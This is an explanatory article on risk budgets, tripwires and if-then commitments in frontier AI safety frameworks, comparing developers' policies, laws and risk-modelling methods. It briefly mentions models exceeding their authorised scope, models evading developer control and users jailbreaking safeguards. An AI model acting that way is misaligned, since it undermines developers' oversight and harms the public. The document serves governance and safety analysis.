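# Risk budgets and tripwires set in advance for frontier AI releases

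## What risk budgets and tripwires are

Risk budgets and tripwires are limits that an AI developer or a government sets before a new model exists. A risk budget is a total amount of tolerable risk, and each release uses up part of it. A tripwire is a testable condition, such as a model's ability to break into well-defended computers, paired with a response that the developer has promised in advance. Both apply mainly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and to severe harms: biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Most companies that build such models have published a policy on these risks, usually called a safety framework.

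OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows the use of setting a limit in advance. On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had defined a critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. The framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. OpenAI then paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).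 By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), it had decided that the model did meet the threshold and had delayed parts of the development and release to strengthen protections. It released Astra on 3 September.

It is debatable whether a partial pause counted as the halt the clause described. But nobody at the company had to decide in August, with a launch approaching, how much hacking skill would be too much.

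### The terms, in a small example

A risk tolerance is the largest amount of risk a decision-maker will accept, stated in advance as a likelihood and a severity over a period. An example is "less than one chance in a thousand per year that our models contribute to a disaster costing $10 billion or more." "Our models should be safe" doesn't qualify, because it gives no likelihood, severity or period. A risk budget treats a risk tolerance as a total that capabilities and releases use up.

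A hypothetical developer with that tolerance accepts a risk of 10 in 10,000 each year. Its analysts estimate that the chat model it already sells accounts for 4 in 10,000 and its coding model for 3 in 10,000, which leaves 3 in 10,000 for the next model. Adding the risks is accurate enough when they are this small. If the two are independent, their exact combined risk is 6.9988 in 10,000 rather than 7.

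Because the developer can't measure a risk of 3 in 10,000 directly, it can give the model 100 hacking tasks and ask its analysts what score would correspond to that risk under the current safeguards. The analysts say 60, so the developer sets its tripwire there and will not release a model that solves 60 or more tasks until stronger safeguards are working.

The next model solves 45 tasks, which leaves 15 tasks of headroom, the measured distance between a model and the next tripwire. The testers may have missed five tasks that the model could solve with better prompting, and better tools could add another five before the next round of tests. So the developer keeps 10 tasks of headroom as a safety buffer and begins its preset response at 50. When an updated version of the model later solves 52, the developer acts, although the tripwire is still eight tasks away.

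Even this simplified example has weaknesses. The analysts relied entirely on judgement to turn 3 in 10,000 into a tripwire of 60 tasks, and that figure applies only to the safeguards they assumed. With better safeguards, the same score would use less of the budget. Three new models that each solve 59 tasks would also all stay below the tripwire, but together they would use nearly three times the remaining budget. Somebody has to keep a running total, because testing one model at a time will not show that the models together exceed the budget.

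### Limits on risk, capability, computation and outcomes

The example combined a limit on risk with a limit on capability. Developers and regulators also use limits on computation and on outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the large developers' industry body, compares all four kinds of limit.

A risk limit caps the likelihood and size of the harm itself, so it is the most directly tied to what the public cares about. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have empirical data and engineers understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record, their models may fail in ways nobody has seen, and much of the harm depends on how people use the models. The Forum considers risk limits hard to apply without reliable estimates,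 but expects them to offer the more direct basis for decisions if such estimates become available.

A capability limit is an ability that would be intolerable in a model without safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testers can check for such an ability far more easily than they can estimate the chance of a pandemic. But capability limits don't account for how a model is deployed, and the same ability poses a different level of danger in a model that anyone can download than in one that only a few vetted laboratories use.

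Computation, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is the easiest of the four to measure, and a developer can plan it before training starts. So far, capability has risen with computation. But better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability, so a fixed limit will miss some small, dangerous models and flag many large, harmless ones for examination. The Forum would use it only as a first filter.

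To set a limit on outcomes, a developer starts from the disaster and works backwards. Meta's framework, excerpted at length in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could lead to them. One outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and one scenario that could lead to it is a small group of such people consistently carrying out complex laboratory protocols. Meta then asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable the scenario. The advantage of this approach is that the scenarios can stay the same while models change. But on a plain reading of "uniquely", a model that only matches the help available elsewhere does not reach the limit, however harmful that help may be.

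The Forum calls capability limits an effective compromise between limits on risk and limits on computation. It also notes that developers use capability limits most, so it is endorsing existing practice. The practical argument for them is still sound, because a team can run a hacking test this month, whereas any figure for the yearly chance of catastrophe would be open to dispute. But only a limit on risk can serve as a budget, because likelihoods can be added together, at least roughly, and capabilities can't.

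### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained the logic of tripwires in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He calls the idea "if-then commitments", a term he credits to an earlier paper. A developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying release or further development if necessary to ensure this.

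In his worked example, the tripwire capability is the ability to coach a malicious person step by step so that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The notes to the primer define this more precisely than most company policies do. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance could mean more than 10 percent.

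The required safeguard has two parts, because people can get around a model's refusals in two ways. Users can "jailbreak" a model by finding patterns of dialogue that get it to break its own rules, so the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can remove the refusals altogether, so the developer must also store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them.

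The developer also has a duty to stop. If it cannot provide these safeguards, it should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, since a company that waits until the model has the capability will already have the dangerous weights on its servers. Without this duty, a developer could find the capability, lack the safeguards and release the model anyway without breaking its commitment.

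When Karnofsky wrote, most tests used tasks much easier than building a weapon, such as answering questions about biology. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model is far from the tripwire, but passing one is weaker evidence that the model has reached it. Karnofsky addresses this with the buffer, which means acting when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived.

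The primer describes several limits of the approach. Testers can never fully rule out that a model has a given ability, because a different prompt or an extra tool might bring it out. The approach is poorly suited to harm that builds up through many small incidents, because it depends on foreseeing a distinct catastrophe and preventing it. Voluntary promises will not keep companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and a careful developer may lose ground to a careless one. For that last case, Karnofsky suggests that early commitments can include an escape clause, releasing a developer from its promise if a rival outside the arrangement comes close to building more capable models. He expects regulation to be necessary eventually.

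### Why fix the limit early

Commercial pressure peaks when a model is ready to sell. In late September 2026, on the eve of its developer conference, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that safety involves "a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the pressure to release it: users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and rivals had a strong incentive to exploit the gap. OpenAI resisted this pressure, but the case shows how much a company has to withstand if it weighs the trade-off when a model is ready to sell. Jackson concludes that no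 private company should make such a decision alone.

The second consideration is time. Strong protection against theft of weights can take years to prepare, and reliable resistance to jailbreaks was still an open research problem when Karnofsky wrote. A developer that knows its tripwire and has a forecast of when its models will reach it can work backwards from that date to plan its hiring. Anthropic said that its security and red-teaming groups, among others, had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready. In a later paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) makes difficulty a criterion, so that a tripwire is worth having only where the safeguards are hard to put in place. If an easy measure removes the risk, the developer can install it as soon as the risk looks plausible, without waiting for a tripwire.

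A written limit also gives outsiders something to check, provided they can tell when a model has reached it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects researchers' complaints about the first generation of frameworks, and vagueness tops the list. For instance, OpenAI's original framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" to would-be weapon makers, and reasonable observers could disagree about whether a model provided it. The British government had already recommended a stricter standard, with thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. A tripwire that falls short of this standard may still help a company plan, but it makes it hard for the public to hold the company accountable.

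People who write limits for models that do not exist yet may guess wrong about which dangers matter. Karnofsky concedes this but argues that many different threats call for the same safeguards. For example, secure storage of weights is useful whether a thief wants the model for advice on bioweapons or for a purpose nobody has thought of.

### What the published policies contain

Three frameworks have shaped the rest. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023 as the first of its kind, pairs capability thresholds with graded sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, named after laboratory biosafety levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. It requires safeguards before release at the High threshold and during development as well at the Critical threshold. Google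 DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The companies keep revising these frameworks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was working on a new version in August 2026.

METR compared the twelve policies that developers had published by December 2025 and recorded which elements each one included.

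| Element | Policies with it (of 12) | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

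Different developers lack different elements, so the totals slightly overstate how complete their policies are. Only six developers have capability thresholds and both kinds of halting condition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The count also doesn't measure how strong each clause is. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, states without qualification that it must pause further capabilities development if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. The Google DeepMind passage that METR lists under the same heading gives examples of when the company will judge a risk acceptable, including when the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

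Most existing policies contain tripwires, but hardly any contain a budget, though some contain parts of one. OpenAI's framework specifies a severity, because it counts a harm as severe if it kills or badly injures people in the thousands or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no likelihood or period. xAI commits to deploying a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test and is dishonest less than half the time on a test named MASK. These limits apply to each system separately, and nothing carries over from one system to the next. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the policies against standard risk management, gives one of them 16 percent for turning a risk tolerance into measurable criteria.

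Lawmakers have largely asked for what the companies were already doing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do, and lets developers decide whether to add risk estimates. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. Neither requires a figure for total risk, and a developer can satisfy both with tripwires chosen by informed guesswork. In December 2024, Karnofsky observed that companies had published their tripwires without explaining how they arrived at them. The non-profit SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes stating the tolerable risk first and then deriving the test scores from it.

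## Setting the total: how much risk, in what unit, decided by whom

To state its tolerable risk before it picks any test scores, a developer has to decide what counts as harm, how likely that harm may be, over what period, and whose models the limit covers. Each decision can change the permitted risk by a large factor.

### Which harm

Deaths and money are the obvious units. The main alternative is a named event, such as a terrorist group obtaining a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) surveys the limits that other industries use and points out that the likelihood of such an event is usually easier to estimate than the harm that follows. But it is harder to say how often to tolerate the event, because it might kill nobody or a great many people.

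In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, SaferAI accepts risk limits defined by named events for now, but would later define them by numerical severity. One of its examples is a limit of 10 percent per year on the chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. "Damage" could cover an hour's power cut or a ruined dam. If the risk stayed at 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one such event in a decade would be about 65 percent.

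A limit with a single severity line, such as "$10 billion or more", has a different weakness, because it treats every disaster above the line alike. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit avoids this by getting stricter as accidents get larger. The highest acceptable probability falls with the square of the number of deaths, from 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people to 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000.

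The limit also needs a rule on which harms to attribute to the model. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting direct effects, such as an attack by a criminal using the model, but not the unemployment of workers it displaces. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, they would count only the increase that AI causes. They would measure that increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks.

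### What "1 percent" means

Suppose four developers each release six models a year, and someone proposes a 1 percent limit on the chance of a certain disaster. The table shows the yearly risk this limit permits, depending on what the 1 percent applies to.

| The 1 percent applies to | Yearly risk from one developer | Yearly risk from all four |
|---|---|---|
| each release | 5.9% | 21.4% |
| each developer, per year | 1.0% | 3.9% |
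| all developers together, per year | 0.25% | 1.0% |

The loosest reading permits about 21 times as much risk as the strictest. The figures assume that the models fail independently and that any harm occurs within a year of release. If all the models shared a weakness, the chance of at least one disaster would be lower, but several could happen together.

Koessler and colleagues observe that a yearly limit suits the way companies plan. But building a biological weapon may take several years, so a developer that counted only harm within 12 months of a release would leave out such an attack. A limit per release also needs an end date, because people may use a model for years and a developer cannot recall weights once they are public.

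SaferAI defines the tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems (the last row of the table). A single developer can't apply that limit until someone assigns it a share.

### Spending and dividing the budget

Under SaferAI's proposal, developers may take on risk up to the total, which they divide among capabilities, each with its own disaster scenarios. A company that wants to focus on coding would set aside a larger share for cyberattacks. Experts would advise on the division, considering each capability's expected benefits and the company's priorities.

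The hypothetical developer with a budget of 10 in 10,000 per year could allot 7 of the 10 to cyberattacks and 3 to biological attacks. Its analysts would then split each model's risk into the same two categories.

| Risk per year, in 10,000ths | Cyber | Biological | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Chat model, on sale | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Coding model, on sale | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Next model, as tested | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
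| Left after release | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The next model fits the total exactly but exceeds the cyber share by half a point. The developer could improve its safeguards against hacking until the model adds only 2 points, or it could transfer the unused half point from biology. SaferAI's description doesn't rule out the transfer. But if managers can move risk between shares whenever a model exceeds one, only the total constrains them.

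American rocket-launch rules changed in a similar way. Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. In 2016 they replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The total allowed rose only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million, which would have broken the old rule, could satisfy the new one if its other risks were small.

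A transfer can also change how much harm the budget allows. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cyber disaster above the developer's $10 billion line costs $20 billion on average and a biological one costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is then $14 million a year from the 7 points for cyber and $300 million from the 3 points for biology. Biology accounts for more than 95 percent of the expected loss despite having less than a third of the budget. Moving a point from cyber to biology would add $98 million a year to the expected loss while leaving the total at 10 points. A developer could prevent this by weighting each point by severity, or by borrowing the Dutch approach and setting stricter limits for larger disasters.

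SaferAI also suggests measuring cyber risk in economic damage and biological risk in deaths. Each unit suits its risk, but a developer can't add the two without putting a price on a life, so it must either set that price or keep two budgets with no transfers between them. Either way, the developer then turns each share into test scores and safeguard targets, which SaferAI calls key risk indicators and key control indicators.

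### Should a limit on risk decide a release?

Koessler and colleagues call a limit on risk a risk threshold. They consider it more principled than a capability threshold because a company can focus on the wrong capability. Measuring dangers in a common unit also lets a company compare them. If it sets its thresholds for hacking and persuasion separately, it may accept far more risk from one than the other without noticing.

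A risk threshold also lets engineers find the cheapest effective safeguards, because it doesn't prescribe any. And it accounts for likelihood. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies setting capability thresholds mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict when attackers have no access to the model or society has good defences.

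However, the estimate is hard to produce. The record of AI failures is short, and the worst outcomes are rare by nature. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on would-be attackers and society's weak points.

A fixed threshold also tempts a company to lower its risk estimate, since it can't change the limit. Expressing the estimate as a number makes it look more rigorous than it is. One remedy is to break the scenario into steps and have separate assessors judge how much a model helps with each: devising a biological weapon, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. That makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the final figure.

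Some critics object that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for any supplier to foresee or answer for them all. Koessler and colleagues partly agree, and think risk thresholds are most justified where a single event could cause great harm and no company further down the chain could be held responsible. Others may object that people can't agree on the value of a life or on how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model, but don't write them down.

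They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding on a release. A risk estimate above the threshold might oblige the company to run more tests or to inform its board or a regulator, who could have a veto, but it would not automatically block the release.

Under this arrangement, a company still has to rely on unreliable estimates of how much risk a given level of hacking skill brings, but experts can argue over those estimates before a launch depends on them. A bigger weakness is how much freedom the company keeps. Koessler and colleagues would let it leave a capability threshold unchanged even when its own estimates suggest the threshold is too loose, if the capability has substantial benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. A company eager to release can often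 find such a reason. Still, given how poor the estimates are, a strict rule would give a false sense of precision, and the notice to a board or regulator is probably the most useful part of the proposal for now.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur less than once per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours, so no manufacturer can confirm the figure by watching a new design. Engineers instead build the estimate from smaller parts. As *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* explains, aviation and nuclear power use event trees, which follow the consequences of an initial fault, and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes.

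The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals are set relative to the risks people near a nuclear plant already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to their existing risk of accidental death, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to their existing risk of dying from cancer. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators use the goals when judging whether plants in general need new safety requirements. This is close to the indirect role they recommend for AI risk thresholds, so nuclear power is a better model than aviation for their proposal.

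British nuclear regulators set two thresholds for the yearly risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer with two such thresholds would have a duty to improve its safeguards well before it reached the upper one.

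AI developers can copy the form of these limits more easily than the method behind them. They can draw a fault tree for a biological attack, but they have no long record of failures to estimate the probabilities from. Unlike a worn pump or engine, an attacker looks for a way around the safety system and will try another jailbreak when the first one fails. New models also arrive within months, so experience with one may be a poor guide to the next.

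Aviation's units also fit AI poorly. A flight hour is a sensible measure of exposure because every passenger faces roughly the same danger per hour in the air. An hour of chatbot use is almost always harmless, and a handful of users could account for most of the danger. Aviation's limit is also a rate, so it permits more accidents as flying increases, but a risk budget has to hold the total down even as use grows.

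Other dangerous industries don't agree on the right level either, so anyone who proposes to hold AI to their standard has to choose which industry to follow. Many regulators limit any one person's risk of death to 1 in a million per year. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, a 100,000-fold difference.

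Regulators can also set the level by looking at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving, or by weighing costs against benefits. Shipping regulators took the second approach. They used company revenue as a measure of benefit, calculated aviation's revenue per death, and applied the same ratio to shipping. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific advance. It would also count what users pay for a model whose risks fall on other people.

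### Definitions of catastrophe in law

California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

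New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar definition of "critical harm". The harm had to include at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and result from such a weapon or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The state has since amended the act to follow California's law more closely.

These definitions give a severity but no maximum likelihood or time period, so neither is a risk tolerance. If one developer estimated the chance of such an incident at 1 in 100 per year and another at 1 in a million, neither definition would show whether either figure was too high. The words "foreseeable and material" exclude far-fetched risks but don't limit how much realistic risk may remain. In California, a developer's published framework must address the risks that meet the definition, but the developer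 chooses how much risk is acceptable. It can be fined for breaking its own framework.

Companies draw the severity line at other levels. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI's line is far higher, at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A biological attack that killed 500 people and caused $20 billion in damage with expert help from a model would exceed California's line and xAI's but not OpenAI's.

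### What developers have stated

In December 2025 SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria, from 0 for no mention of a practice to 100 for an exemplary one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the setting of a risk tolerance separately. Four-fifths of that score depends equally on whether the developer describes its tolerance at least in words, whether it attaches a probability to a harmful scenario, and whether it gives both probability and severity as numbers. The remaining fifth depends on how the developer arrived at the tolerance, including whether it consulted the public or regulators and justified any departure from the norms of other industries.

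Meta scored highest with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. The other nine scored below 10. Meta earned 75 on the first criterion for its list of catastrophic outcomes. It earned 10 on the second for stating its hope that others will work on quantifying risks and benefits. All 12 developers scored 0 on the third criterion.

Google DeepMind scored 4 percent. It doesn't define the "heightened risk of severe harm" that its thresholds mark. It also declines to set criteria for acceptable risk from models that might pursue their own aims, because it says its thresholds for those models are exploratory.

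The exact scores are best read loosely. SaferAI graded companies against its own proposal and had helped G42 write one of the frameworks. On the second criterion, OpenAI received 10 for putting numbers on severe harm, while xAI received 0 even though its definition also has numbers. The grading also covers a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. But the main finding takes little judgement to confirm, since none of the 12 frameworks specified what probability of severe harm the company would accept.

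### Who should decide

Koessler and colleagues agree with SaferAI that regulators should ultimately decide how much risk to allow. A company earns revenue from its AI, but most of the people who would suffer from an AI disaster have no say in the company's decisions. Regulators have better incentives and, in a democracy, a stronger claim to decide on the public's behalf.

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) compare AI with food and medicines, where the law doesn't let manufacturers alone decide whether their products are safe. They want governments, academics and civil society to help choose the thresholds as well as test models against them. They also doubt that the industry's joint bodies can fill this role, because the leading developers provide nearly all of those bodies' funding.

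The case for letting developers decide is mostly practical. They already choose a level of risk whenever they pick one set of safeguards over a stronger one, but outsiders can't see it. SaferAI therefore wants them to state a figure now, without waiting for a regulator. Even a high figure would be useful, because people could see if the company later relaxed it. Developers also know their own models best. Some people argue that rigid public commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. If so, an early legal limit could distort assessments across the industry.

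SaferAI says developers in this interim role should consult the public, seek guidance from regulators where they can, and explain any departure from other industries' norms. The grading suggests that their frameworks did almost none of this. Eleven of the 12 developers scored 0 on consultation, and the other, Google DeepMind, scored 10 for referring to research and industry forums. None scored above 0 on explaining departures.

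Much of the disagreement goes away if the decision is split in two. The first part is how much risk the public should bear, a question of values on which developers have no special expertise and a large financial interest. The second is how much risk a particular model adds, a factual question on which the developer holds much of the evidence. A regulator could set the total and check the risk estimates, and developers could work out how to stay within the total. An industry-wide limit needs an arrangement like this anyway, because no company can tell its competitors how much of the budget they may use. A national regulator would also have trouble limiting developers abroad, whose models can cause harm in its country too.

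## Turning the total into tripwires

The hypothetical developer's analysts relied on judgement alone to translate a risk of 3 in 10,000 into a score of 60 hacking tasks. SaferAI has developed a more systematic method, though it still depends on expert judgement.

### Risk indicators and control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* turns a risk tolerance into tripwires using two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator measures danger, usually as a model's score on a test of a dangerous capability. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by the number of conversations per month in which users get past them. A given tolerance and score determine the minimum level of protection needed to keep the risk within the tolerance. More generally, fixing any two of the tolerance, the score and the level of protection determines the third.

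Suppose the hypothetical developer has 3 in 10,000 left in its risk budget for its next model. Its analysts think a model that solves 60 hacking tasks would pose a risk of 30 in 10,000 without safeguards. To stay within the budget, the safeguards can let through at most a tenth of attempted misuse. If the best available safeguards let through a fifth, the developer has to settle for a weaker model whose risk without safeguards is at most 15 in 10,000. If it releases the stronger model with those safeguards, it accepts a risk of 6 in 10,000, whatever tolerance it has published. SaferAI observes that few safeguards exist against the worst outcomes, so developers mostly have to treat the level of protection as fixed and limit capability.

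An example that SaferAI labels fictional pairs a score of 60 percent on a hacking test called Cybench with "security level 3" on a scale of protection against theft. The pairing is meant to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1 percent per year. Protection against theft doesn't stop jailbreaks, so SaferAI asks for separate control indicators for containment and deployment.

It also calls for a third kind, for models so capable that tests can no longer show them to be harmless. The developer would then need positive evidence that the model won't cause harm. One suggested measure is the share of the model's internal components that researchers can reverse-engineer. As of early 2025, SaferAI knew of no method that gave such strong assurance for language models. So for a model that might act against its developer, one of the three quantities is missing and can't be worked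 out from the other two.

### Building a risk model

A risk model links a score to a risk by describing, step by step, how a capability could lead to harm and putting a number on each step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives a six-step method for building one. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to hacking.

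The analysts first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, and they drop those that are implausible or rare. For hacking they keep nine, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. This selection favours attacks that have happened before, so it could miss new kinds, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with self-spreading software. Murray and colleagues accept this limitation because they look only 12 months ahead.

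Next, the analysts break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. The chance of success is calculated from the chances of smaller steps, which the cyber study takes from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 hacking tactics. If an attack requires three steps and each has a 50 percent chance, the whole attack succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. If there are two independent routes and each has a 50 percent chance, at least one works 75 percent of the time. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but the analysts have to list every route and will miss any they don't think of.

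In the third step, they estimate the risk in a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. For hacking, they used incident reports, police data and case studies. To check that their expert reviewers were paying attention, they altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. That is reassuring about that reviewer, but the underlying data are still poor because attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet.

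The fourth step is to choose the key risk indicators. The analysts want tests that other researchers accept, that resemble the real task, and that the best models are still far from mastering. Murray and colleagues reviewed two dozen hacking tests and chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Neither covers tricking people into giving up a password, so the analysts had to extrapolate from puzzle-solving for that part of an attack.

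The last two steps are to use the expert survey to estimate how much each factor changes as a model's score rises, and then to combine the estimates.

### How the experts were asked

The cyber study surveyed human experts on only one of its nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor, they showed the experts five test tasks of increasing difficulty. They asked what the factor would be if attackers had full access to an AI that could reliably solve a given task but no harder ones. "Reliably" meant more than nine times out of ten.

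Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Ten factors and five tasks could require 50 sets of answers per round, so the researchers left out any step at which attackers already succeed at least 85 percent of the time. The experts first answered alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, then revised their answers alone. The process takes weeks or months.

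To combine the experts' answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to estimate yearly damage. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of estimates. Each estimate uses only one expert's ranges, so it never mixes different experts' assumptions.

The experts agreed fairly well on probabilities but much less on quantities, such as the number of attackers. Their disagreement over quantities grew as the test tasks got harder, and a tripwire meant to catch future models depends on the harder tasks. Some answers also suggested carelessness or confusion. One expert gave a figure one third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

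For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. They compared simulated and human estimates on the ransomware scenario. The simulated probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but the simulated quantities were up to 70 percent lower, and the total increase in risk was in some cases less than a tenth of the human figure. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. In two of them, the simulated estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 made attacks less harmful, partly because their ranges were narrower than the baseline's.

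In principle, a developer can use such a model to set its tripwire at the hardest task for which the estimated risk still fits within the cyber share of its risk budget. It must first scale that share down, because the modelled scenarios cover only part of all cyber risk. If they cover half, their estimated risk may use only half of the share.

But two groups of estimators who disagree tenfold about the risk can put the tripwire on very different tasks, so a company could move it by changing whom it asks. The method also captures uncertainty about average damage better than it captures the rare, enormous losses that a risk budget is mainly meant to limit. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They see more value in publishing the numbers so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree, which seems the right use for now.

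### A worked example: public access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used the same structure to estimate the harm from a specific level of capability. They asked how much cybercrime would increase each year if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, through an ordinary public service. Their formula is:

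added harm = added attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For phishing, they start from 80 million attempts a year and assume AI adds 20 percent, or 16 million. If 12 percent of those succeed at an average cost of $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. They repeat this for ten kinds of attack, and the table combines the last four.

| Kind of attack | Added attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
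|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
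| Elite attacks, including on infrastructure | about 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

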